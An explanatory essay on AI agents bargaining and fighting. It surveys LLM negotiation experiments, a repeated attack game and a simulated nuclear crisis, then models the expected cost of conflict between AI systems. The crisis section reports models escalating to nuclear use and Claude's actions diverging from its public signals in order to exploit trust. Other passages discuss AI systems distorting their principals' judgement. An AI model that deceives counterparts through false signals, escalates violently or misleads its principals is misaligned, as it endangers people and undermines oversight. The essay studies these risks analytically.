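Agents can reach an excellent agreement and still waste much of the agreement's value by taking too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knows how strong demand for a product will be, the seller does not, and the two have to agree on a quantity and a payment.

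The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain before accounting for delay. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu calculated. This delay reduced the joint gain by between 21 and 34 percent of the maximum, depending on how patient the parties were.

These figures are consistent because the first two ignore when the agents agreed. Suppose the best possible contract is worth 100 in the first round and loses a tenth of its value each round after that. Two agents who sign it in the third round have reached agreement, and their terms capture 100 percent of the possible gain, but the contract is by then worth only 81. If they had settled in the first round three times out of four and in the second otherwise, an average of 1.25 rounds, it would have been worth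 97.5 on average. In this example, private information accounts for little of the loss.

Some delay can be part of an equilibrium, as in the earlier example of the patient buyer, but these agents took longer than equilibrium required. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 versus 2.75) but found better contracts, capturing 98.9 percent of the undiscounted gain versus 91.0 percent. Liang and Xu suggest the models were using proposals and rejections to search for good terms.

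How much this matters depends on what the parties actually lose in each round. Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of how much real parties would lose by waiting. Programs that exchange offers in seconds might lose almost nothing over two extra rounds, but they could lose a lot if they were fighting while they negotiated.

The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards companies would normally add. The much lower rates in the tournament may be partly because its agents were prompted to calculate their payoff before each formal move, though the models and tasks also differed.

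More capable models did not always get better terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which Liang and Xu mention, employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings, and the more capable agents got better prices. But in Liang and Xu's own experiment, the strongest Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' best models, keeping only 27 percent of the gain.

### Agents under formal rules

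Economists often try to prevent bargaining failures by designing the rules under which people negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether such rules also work for two of Meta's Llama models, an older one with 8 billion parameters and the newer Llama 4 Scout.

In one task, two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, the first agent values a unit of one good at 2 and a unit of the other at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. If each agent gets all of the good it prefers, the total value is 400. If they split both goods equally, it is 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

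When the agents could talk freely, nearly all of them reached agreements, but these achieved only about 75 percent of the maximum with the older model and 76 percent with Scout. Equal splits would achieve roughly the same, though the values varied between trials. People who make the fixed-pie error miss the same kind of mutually beneficial trade.

Requiring the agents to make offers in a fixed format brought agreement to 100 percent, but it did not reliably lead them to the best agreement. Scout's efficiency rose to 84 percent, while the older model's stayed at 76 percent. Albayaydh and Zhao then added a program that checked each message against the rules before delivering it. This made the results more consistent, especially for the older model, but hardly changed the averages.

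A second task was a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. An agent can never do better than to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. In all 60 trials, the agent that valued the item most won it. The winner bid exactly its value of 90 in every trial with Scout, but in only one of 30 with the older model, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

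These mistakes did no harm because the next agent valued the item at only about 65. If another agent had valued it at 80 and bid accordingly, a bid of 75 would have lost the item to someone who valued it less. An efficient result therefore does not prove that the agents would behave rationally in a slightly different case.

In a third task, three agents had to assign five jobs among themselves, and only one of 24 trials succeeded. This is weak evidence of how AI agents bargain in larger groups, because all three had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and the researchers kept no transcripts that could show why the other trials failed.

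In the first task, the older model appeared to fail in three of its 30 free conversations, but when Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts, they found that two had ended in clear agreements that their software had missed. An earlier version of the software had counted only 70 percent of conversations as successful. The tournament's separate channel for formal offers avoids this problem because it records each acceptance as an action, so no one has to infer it from the text.

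### A game in which attack pays

In the trade experiments, an agent that fails to agree gets nothing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied a game in which agents can harm each other. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent's outcomes, from best to worst, are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

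Chupilkin ran the basic game and three variations: one with three agents, one that told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, and one that let them send messages. The other versions also stopped after ten periods, but the agents did not know when the game would end. Copies of the same model played one another 20 times for each model and version, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The rates for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

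| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The outcomes rank in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in a single period attacking is better whatever the other agent does. A war rate of 65 percent therefore does not mean that the agents made mistakes 65 percent of the time.

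Repeating the game can make peace worthwhile without ruling out war. Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of the four outcomes, but suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3, a period of peace 2, mutual attack 1, and being attacked while holding back 0. If the game continues with probability 1/2 after each peaceful period, lasting peace is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4. An agent that expects lasting peace should keep it, since an attack would bring only 3, but an agent that expects an attack should attack too, to get 1 instead of 0. Lasting peace and immediate war are therefore both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt. An agent choosing between the two should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 1/2 likely to do so.

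Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 27 began with both agents attacking. Each attack was a best response to the other, so these wars are consistent with an equilibrium, though a worse one than peace. In the other 25, one agent attacked while the other held back. The agent that held back misjudged its opponent. With the payoffs above, the attacker did too, because it got 3 when holding back would have given it 4.

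A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because any of the three can start it. If GPT-5 Mini's war rate of 75 percent came from two agents each independently attacking half the time, adding a third would raise the rate to 87.5 percent. The same calculation for every model gives an average of about 71 percent, compared with the 81.3 percent that Chupilkin observed. So more than a third of the increase could come from having another agent. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which went from no wars to 6 in 20 games.

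Chupilkin explains the result when the end is known by *backward induction*, reasoning from the last period to the first. Both agents should attack in period 10 because they have no future to protect. Peace in period 9 therefore gains them nothing, so they should attack in that period too, and so on back to the start. The models' written reasoning often followed these steps, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period.

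The argument holds if only the final outcome counts. But if agents receive a payoff for each peaceful period, an attack also gives up the later payoffs. With the payoffs above, an agent that keeps the peace in period 9 and fights in period 10 gets 2 + 1 = 3, the same as it would get by attacking a peaceful opponent in period 9. In earlier periods, waiting yields more than attacking. Peace until the last period can therefore be an equilibrium too. The basic prompt does not specify which interpretation is correct, so the models may have applied a familiar textbook argument to a game where it did not have to hold.

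### What talk changed

Non-binding messages, known as *cheap talk*, do not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. In the repeated game above, however, they could help two agents reassure each other if both prefer lasting peace.

In Chupilkin's experiment, the war rate was 65 percent without messages and 42.5 percent with them, but the timing of the wars suggests that reading messages did not cause the difference. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in the games with messages began in the first period, before any agent had read one. Among the games that got past the first period without a war, 46 of 47 stayed peaceful with messages and 28 of 29 without them.

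The number of wars therefore fell mostly because the agents knew they would be able to send messages, or because of some other effect of the changed prompt. An agent might hold back at first because it expects to be able to build trust later. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. Some agents became more willing to hold back, but they had no protection if their opponent attacked.

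In some of the games, GPT-5 proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it one period in advance. This rule would remove the advantage of surprise if both sides followed it, but nothing in the game enforced it.

Talk may have more effect on who benefits from an agreement. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share that GPT-5 Mini obtained as a buyer rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent, while results for Google's stronger models shifted in the seller's favour. The ranking of the three companies by the buyer's share stayed the same. Bergemann and colleagues allowed messages in every negotiation, so their tournament cannot show how messages affected the results.

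### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared what models announced with what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios concerned alliances or scarce resources, and in others a leader feared a first strike or the fall of the regime.

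Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what they would do and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action was replaced would know that this was an accident.

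Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule turned into full-scale war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

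Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75 percent of turns, and Gemini on 50 percent. Claude's signals were much less reliable at higher levels of escalation. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels, but were more aggressive than its signals 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Payne interprets this as building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. The pattern fits that interpretation but does not by itself show that Claude planned it.

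GPT-5.2's behaviour in games without a deadline was a poor guide to what it did in games with one. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of cases and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of games. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint failed to predict the change. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move.

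GPT-5.2 was also more aggressive under deadlines in this experiment, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment were when they knew when it would end. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

### Which causes the experiments can tell apart

Private information, unenforceable promises and incompatible demands can all lead to the same failure. To identify the cause, an experiment has to change one of them and hold the others fixed. The five designs differ in how far they do this.

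| Experiment | Private information | Binding agreements | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Always present | Always | Always allowed |
| Liang and Xu | Always present, with an equilibrium for comparison | Always | Allowed in some tests and removed in others |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Always present | Always | Free or in a fixed format |
| Chupilkin | None about payoffs | Never | Varied |
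| Payne | Present, including about accidents | Never | Always allowed |

In all the trade experiments an accepted offer is final, so no deal fails because one side might break it. But agents can still fail to agree because they don't know each other's limits, make incompatible demands, or bargain badly. Bergemann and colleagues never let the agents see both limits, so it is unclear how many deals failed because of private information. If agents that could see both limits also failed 6 percent of the time, private information would not be the main cause.

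Liang and Xu come closer to separating these causes by comparing the agents with an equilibrium for the same private information. Any delay beyond that equilibrium must come from something other than private information. The agents could be using poor strategies, or each could be responding sensibly to wrong beliefs about the other.

In Chupilkin's game, everyone knows how the outcomes rank, so uncertainty about strength cannot explain the wars. The agents also cannot make binding commitments. An agent loses a different amount by breaking the peace when the game has a known end than when the end is unknown, so comparing these versions is the closest the experiment comes to testing commitment. A direct test would let agents sign an enforceable agreement not to attack. The experiments with readable programs mentioned earlier come closer to this.

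The nuclear simulation cannot separate the causes, because in every game the two sides are unsure of each other's intentions, cannot make binding promises, may misread accidents and have to act simultaneously. Some scenarios describe one side as rising and the other as declining. In every game of this type, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. But according to one model's reasoning, the scenario included an explicit warning that the opportunity might not return, so much of the argument was already in the prompt.

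The two leaders may also have had nothing to gain by settling. Payne scored every game as a win for one side, so if the models understood their task as winning, no settlement could have been better for both. Their refusal to concede would then be weaker evidence of how they treat an opponent who shares their interest in peace.

### How far the results extend

The wording of a prompt can change how a model plays. Of the features Liang and Xu varied, the patience assigned to the agents accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gain. Chupilkin used one wording for each version of the game. The basic prompt put attacking a peaceful opponent first in its list and called it the best outcome. He argues that no experiment can test every wording, and that it matters more that all four models responded in broadly the same direction. That agreement makes it less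 likely that one unusual model produced the results, but all four could have reacted to the same words.

The nuclear simulation gave the models leaders to play, and described one of them as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. When a model playing that leader wrote about using its unpredictability as a weapon, it may only have been acting the part. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

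Simulations of this kind cannot show whether the models would act the same way with real weapons. A model may identify a crisis as fictional and write what a dramatic story would contain. It may also treat a real crisis as fiction, so the simulated behaviour is not necessarily harmless.

The conflict experiments are small. Claude Sonnet had no wars in 20 basic games, which is compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14 percent. In the nuclear simulation, each model's record covers 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a model that used tactical weapons in 86 percent of games did so in only one more appearance than a model at 79 percent. GPT-5.2's losing record without a deadline comes from four games against other models. The trade experiments include thousands of negotiations, but they cover only a few kinds of sale and a few models.

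Newer models may behave differently. The tournament used models from 2025, and the two Llama models were much less capable than the best models of their time. In these experiments, more capable models made fewer errors of some kinds. For example, the strongest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted no loss-making contracts. But greater capability did not reduce war in the same way. GPT-5 went to war in 95 percent of its basic games, compared with 75 percent for the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

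The theory predicts this difference. A better reasoner will avoid the mistake of selling below its minimum, but attacking an opponent that is likely to attack is not a mistake. A more capable model might still be more peaceful, for instance because its training has made it care more about other agents. This may be true of the later Anthropic models that gave up points to help a group. Such a model would also need to expect the same restraint from its opponent.

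## The expected cost of conflict between AI systems

How much AI systems can expect to lose through conflict depends on how many disputes they have, how likely bargaining is to fail, and how much a failure destroys. For any one kind of dispute,

expected loss = number of disputes × chance of failure × loss per failure.

The total is the sum of these products over every kind of dispute.

### Why one dispute can outweigh a million

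Suppose AI agents have a million small disputes a year over prices and deadlines. Bargaining fails in 6 percent of them, about the failure rate in the trade tournament described earlier, and each failure costs 10. In the same year, two systems that control weapons or power grids have one dispute. It is very unlikely to end in a fight, but a fight would cost a billion.

| Kind of dispute | Number | Chance of failure | Loss per failure | Expected loss |
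|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 10 | 600,000 |
| Large | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The large dispute accounts for most of the expected loss, even though it would occur in only one year out of 1,000. Someone who kept records for ten years would have a 99 percent chance of seeing only the small losses.

The average deal rate in this example is 94 percent. If the large dispute became ten times as likely to end in a fight, the total expected loss would rise from 1.6 million to 10.6 million, but the deal rate would fall by less than one part in a hundred million. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about the large dispute from deal rates in trade experiments. To show with 95 percent confidence that its chance of failure is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials that closely resemble the real dispute, with no failures.

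Multiplying overall averages can also overstate the expected cost. The loss if bargaining fails, averaged across all these disputes, is about 1,010. Multiplying that by a failure rate of 6 percent and a million disputes gives about 61 million, nearly 40 times the correct figure, because bargaining is least likely to fail in the dispute where failure would do the most damage.

If many of the agents are copies of one model, a single flaw could make thousands of negotiations fail at once. The formula still gives the right average, but losses would vary much more from year to year. Failures that happen together might also do more damage than the same number spread over time, which would raise the loss per failure.

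There seems to be no published estimate of the probability of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems, or of its expected cost. Clifton and colleagues assume without argument that the expected losses are high enough to make the subject worth studying. Torges writes that the worst bargaining failures could cause human extinction or something worse, but gives no probability. Any estimate would be very sensitive to its inputs, since two people who differ by a factor of ten on each of the three quantities can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the result.

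### More destructive weapons

Doubling the damage from a fight may not double the expected loss, because agents that know how destructive a fight would be may take fewer risks.

In the earlier example of private information, A could make a safe offer or a risky one that a strong B would refuse. Fighting cost A 10 and B 15. If we multiply both costs by *k*, a weak B will accept 40 − 15*k* and a strong B will accept 70 − 15*k*, so B will accept less as *k* grows. The risky offer is then worth 48 + 5*k* to A on average, and the safe offer is worth 30 + 15*k*.

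| *k* | Risky offer | Safe offer | Chance of war | Loss from a war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 45 | 0.4 | 25 | 10 |
| 1.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 0.4 | 42.5 | 17 |
| 1.8 | 57 | 57 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Below *k* = 1.8, A keeps gambling, and the expected loss rises with the damage. At 1.8, A is indifferent between gambling and the safe offer, and if it chooses the safe offer, the expected loss falls to zero. More destructive weapons can therefore raise or lower the expected loss, depending on whether they change A's decision.

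The drop is this sudden only because A always holds the same belief about B. Suppose instead that A meets many opponents, and the probabilities it assigns to their being weak are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If these probabilities are accurate, the results are as follows.

| *k* | Chance of war | Loss from a war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 12.5% | 30 | 3.75 |
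| 2.6 | 5% | 65 | 3.2 |

War becomes 13 times as destructive between the first row and the last, but the expected loss less than doubles. The loss peaks at *k* = 1.2 and then slowly declines.

Deterrence of this kind works only on agents that judge the risk correctly. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and a driver should dare only if the probability that the other will swerve is above 5/6. If each driver lost 99 instead, the threshold would be about 98 percent. But two drivers who are each wrongly 99 percent sure that the other will swerve would still crash, and each would lose 11 times as much. Making war more destructive also does not prevent a war that starts by accident.

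### Losses without fighting

Agents can lose a great deal without fighting if they spend heavily on preparing to fight. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much both sides have spent on arms. In the simplest version, a side that bought half of all the arms wins half the time.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 of it. If they expect to settle by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning, each will spend 25 on arms, because at that level one more unit of spending brings exactly one more unit of the prize. Each side then receives 50, which leaves it 25 after its spending on arms. Together they spend half the value of the prize on arms, even though they never fight.

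Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that the bargaining rule affects how much the parties arm. Under a different rule, each side receives what it would expect from war plus half of what peace saves. Arms then affect only how the 60 that would survive a war is divided, so each side spends 15 on arms.

| How the dispute ends | Arms, each side | Destroyed by war | Left for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 15 | 40 | 30 |
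| Settlement by chances of winning | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Settlement that splits the savings | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Binding agreement not to arm | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the parties can improve their odds of winning by arming, a settlement that matches those odds rewards them for doing so. This problem did not arise in the earlier examples, where the odds were fixed. Both parties would prefer an agreement not to arm, but without enforcement either could take the whole prize by secretly acquiring a few weapons.

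The waste grows with the number of rivals. If *n* parties compete for a prize worth 100 and divide it in proportion to their arms, together they spend 100(*n* − 1)/*n* on arms, which is 50 with two parties, 75 with four and 90 with ten. Skaperdas argues in *Warlord Competition* that competition by force usually leaves people poorer because it diverts resources into arming and fighting, whereas more competition in ordinary markets usually leaves them better off.

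Arming can also make war more likely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. A state that arms to deter its rival has to pay for those arms, which makes peace less valuable to it and attacking more tempting. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it. This can happen even if neither state is uncertain about the other's motives.

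Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, add a force that works in the opposite direction, the cost of staying armed during peace. Suppose two equally armed sides share 100 in each of ten rounds, and each must spend 10 per round on arms to keep its half. Peace is worth 10 × (50 − 10) = 400 to each. A war in the first round would destroy 20 percent of the prize in every round, but the winner would keep the rest and no longer need to arm. With even odds of winning, war is worth 10 × 40 − 10 = 390 to each side, so they keep the peace. If each side must instead spend 15 per round, peace is worth only 350 and war is worth 385, so they fight.

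This result assumes that a war does the same damage however heavily armed the sides are. If the damage rises in proportion to their arms, a war between sides that spend 15 each destroys 30 percent of the prize. War is then worth 335, less than the 350 from peace.

Smith and colleagues tested this with people, who first chose how much to invest in arms and then whether to share a resource or fight over it. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from a fight depended on the players' arms than when it did not. Making arms cheaper also increased cooperation, as players armed more heavily and had more to lose. The experiment supports the idea that destructive weapons can deter fighting, at least when people can see the other side's arms and know how much damage those arms would do.

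In these models, two sides may prefer war if they expect a longer future. With arms costing 15 per round and fixed damage of 20 percent, sides that expect only two rounds prefer peace, which is worth 70 to each compared with 65 from war, but sides that expect ten rounds prefer war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that parties who know everything about each other may fight if they care enough about the future, since a victory can improve their position for many years. An AI system that expects to operate indefinitely might have more reason than a person to accept a large loss once to avoid a smaller one that never ends.

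For AI systems, the equivalent of arming would include computing power used for attack and defence, and precautions against theft or sabotage. Monitoring an agreement also takes resources, especially if it means running copies of a counterpart to see how they behave.

Giving in to threats is harder to classify. If system A pays system B 30 not to wreck A's factory, A loses 30 and B gains 30, so the payment destroys nothing. But if B first spent 20 on the means to carry out the threat, and A spent 15 on guards that didn't help, together they have wasted 35 without an attack. The payment also matters to the people A represents, who are 30 poorer because of it.

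### Whether capable systems would avoid these losses

A bargain that avoided any of these losses could make both parties better off, so one might expect the losses to shrink as AI systems become more capable. The reason to expect this is strongest where the losses come from secrecy or distrust, which systems might overcome by inspecting copies of each other or building a joint successor. In the risky-offer example, reliable disclosure would prevent the entire expected loss of 10.

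Systems that reason alike may have another way to cooperate. Clifton notes that an agent following *evidential decision theory*, which treats its own choice as evidence about what others will do, should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a sufficiently similar opponent. With the payoffs used earlier, such an agent should cooperate if the other is more than 2/3 likely to make the same choice. This helps only if the systems are alike, or at least believe they are.

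Clifton gives three reasons why such abilities may not prevent conflict, one of which is competitive pressure. Suppose two systems cannot read each other, but each could spend a month redesigning itself to become readable. Both would be safer if both did so, but a system that did it alone would fall a month behind a rival that might use the lead to defeat it. They could promise to pause together, but neither could yet verify the other's promise. Clifton thinks such pressure is most plausible early in a period when several AI systems are rapidly becoming more powerful.

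AI systems may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings, design a successor or foresee the conflicts their own choices will cause. They would then be little better than people at avoiding war. Some current evidence fits this order. Language models already choose military actions in simulations, though without control of real weapons, while neural networks can still make little use of one another's parameters. People partly control the order because they decide which systems to connect to weapons and infrastructure.

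Both of these arguments concern a transition, and learning to cooperate later does not undo a war that happened during it. The expected cost of conflict therefore depends heavily on how long the transition lasts. If the risk of a catastrophic war is 2 percent a year until systems learn to avoid it, the total risk is 2 percent for a one-year transition and about 10 percent for a five-year one.

Clifton's remaining reason, computational limits, could apply even to very advanced systems. A system might be unable to learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight without running computationally demanding simulations of what that civilisation would do in many situations. The system might also have difficulty checking that the information the civilisation has disclosed is genuine.

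This argument seems weaker for the most destructive disputes, where agents have the most reason to pay for verification. In the risky-offer example, knowing B's strength is worth 10 to A on average, so A would not pay 15 for an inspection. If the payoffs were a million times larger and the inspection still cost 15, A would pay for it. Computational limits are a serious obstacle in such disputes only if verification is impossible or its cost grows with the stakes.

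AI systems can still make incompatible demands even when they are better able to disclose information and make commitments. Renegotiation then limits the damage only if both systems agreed to it before their demands clashed.

### When partial progress makes things worse

Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the losses, and the earlier example of the threatened factory shows how. B demands 30 from A. If B carried out its threat, A would lose 80 and B would lose 5. Let *c* be the probability that B would carry out the threat if A refused. An ordinary A pays if 80*c* is more than 30, which means *c* is above 0.375. Suppose also that one A in five has bound itself never to pay, and that B cannot tell which ones have.

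| *c* | What an ordinary A does | Does B make the threat? | Expected destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuses | No | 0 |
| 0.4 | Pays | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 × 85 = 6.8 |
| 1 | Pays | Yes | 0.2 × 1 × 85 = 17 |

When *c* is 0.3, nobody would pay, so B has no reason to make the threat. Once B's threats become a little more credible, most victims pay, so B threatens everyone and sometimes has to carry out the threat against an A that will not pay. The worst combination in this example is more credible threats with no way for each A to prove whether it has bound itself. If each A could prove this, B would not threaten those that had bound themselves not to pay, and the destruction would fall back to zero.

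The example shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. Clifton's warning is also based partly on the unpublished modelling mentioned earlier, which others cannot check. The warning still gives developers a reason to ask which abilities they are improving, and in what order, before assuming that better means of commitment will reduce the cost of conflict.

### Costs to people

Bystanders may lose much more from a dispute than the parties do, and the parties have no reason to avoid bystanders' losses unless they care about them. Suppose bystanders would also lose 200 if war broke out in the risky-offer example. A still makes the risky offer, since its own payoffs are the same. The bystanders' expected loss is 0.4 × 200 = 80, compared with 10 for A and B.

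The risky offer is worth 8 more to A than the safe one and leads to war with probability 0.4, so A would switch to the safe offer if it counted more than 20 of the 200 in harm to bystanders as a cost to itself. But if B made the final offer, it could offer such an A less, because war would be worse for A. A's owner might therefore hesitate to make A care about bystanders.

Unlike bystanders, the people a system represents can try to make it pursue what they want, which AI researchers call *intent alignment*. Clifton and colleagues ask whether intent alignment would be enough to prevent *unendorsed conflict*, which results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would approve of after proper reflection. This excludes wars that people knowingly order, which better-designed systems would not necessarily prevent.

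Intent alignment would prevent some unendorsed conflict. A system that does what its principal wants would not start a war out of spite picked up in training, and it would have a reason to ask its principal before doing anything irreversible. According to Clifton and colleagues, unendorsed conflict between aligned systems therefore requires that at least one system either misunderstand what its principal wants or lack an ability it needs to cooperate, and that consulting the principal fail to correct the problem.

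They describe several ways in which both could happen.

- Developers might commit themselves to a design that cannot disclose information or make credible promises, and discover too late that their system needs to do so.
- AI systems might unintentionally distort people's judgement. A principal who has relied for months on a system's account of a rival may approve demands that the same person would once have rejected.
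- A catastrophe might leave the principals unable to intervene, so that a system acts on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

A system can also misunderstand its principal. It might be wrong about how bad the principal would consider a particular war, or about how the principal would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. The second mistake is harder to notice because the principal may never have considered the question.

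Torges makes a similar point using the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Soviet governments were both aligned with human values in that both would have considered a nuclear war a moral catastrophe, but they still came close to one. He argues that alignment would be sufficient to prevent conflict only if the two systems had identical goals and both knew it. Two systems that faithfully serve rival owners will be rivals too. Alignment gives them a strong reason to avoid war, but it doesn't determine which settlement they should accept.

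One objection is that people could leave the problem to aligned AI systems, which may soon be much better at this research than humans. Clifton and colleagues accept that much of the work can wait for such assistants, and they favour focusing on what cannot. Clifton's example is a manual for the people who supervise AI systems, on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The manual could leave some bargaining problems unsolved, as long as it kept people and their systems from making a disastrous commitment before they had thought it through.

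### What developers could settle beforehand

Torges doubts that developers can safely leave the matter to their systems. Training may fix the systems' expectations, or their ideas of an acceptable bargain, before they are capable enough to deal with it. He accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to agree on a bargaining rule through discussion, but nothing guarantees that training will favour this.

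Torges sees other reasons why developers have a better chance, besides their not knowing which rule would favour them. He expects people to care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a larger share, and to be less sensitive than AI systems to the size of the prize. He also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argues that negotiators who don't know the full range of possible agreements have a reason to explore it together, whereas those who do know it tend to press for the agreement that suits them best. The uninformed negotiators may settle for less than they could have had, but are less likely to reach a stalemate.

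Developers could still fail to agree on a bargaining standard. Suppose developers A and B each prefer a different one. As with slots 1 and 2 in the Scheduling Game, a shared standard is worth 3 to the developer that prefers it and 1 to the other, and incompatible systems are worth nothing to either. If A is clearly ahead and releases its system first, B does best to adopt A's standard, but in a close race they may choose different standards.

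Successive releases give A and B more chances to agree but also a reason to hold out. Suppose ten releases remain and B has adopted the standard it prefers. If A refuses to follow, it loses 1 in the first release. If B then gives way, A gains an extra 2 in each of the other nine, or 18 in total. Refusing is worthwhile if A thinks the chance of B giving way is greater than 1/18. B can reason in the same way, and their systems remain incompatible while both hold out.

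Torges sees several advantages in building one joint system instead of separate but compatible ones. A joint system would leave no separate systems to bargain, make it harder for a developer to back out, and reduce the pressure to race. But the developers would have to settle their disagreements about what the system should do, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development in general.

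He tentatively expects developers to prefer separate systems, because merging two organisations is expensive and an agreement on standards largely enforces itself. A developer that abandons a shared standard makes its own system incompatible too. This argument is convincing for a choice between two fixed standards, but less so for bargaining behaviour, which can vary by degrees. A developer might publicly adopt the shared standard and secretly train its system to hold out for slightly more, hoping the other system would give way.

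History offers little guidance on joint systems. Countries have worked together on the International Space Station, the Concorde airliner and the particle physics laboratory CERN, but mainly to share costs or expertise. Torges knows of no case in which rivals built a single system to prevent conflict between separate ones. Competition law might also restrict such agreements between commercial developers.

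Some measures could help even if developers are unaware of the problem. Systems from different companies could train together or meet in tournaments before release, which would expose incompatible behaviour while it was still easy to correct. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment, so that later systems would adapt to earlier ones. But Torges points out that the first system released would then set the standard for all the others, which would give every developer another reason to hurry.
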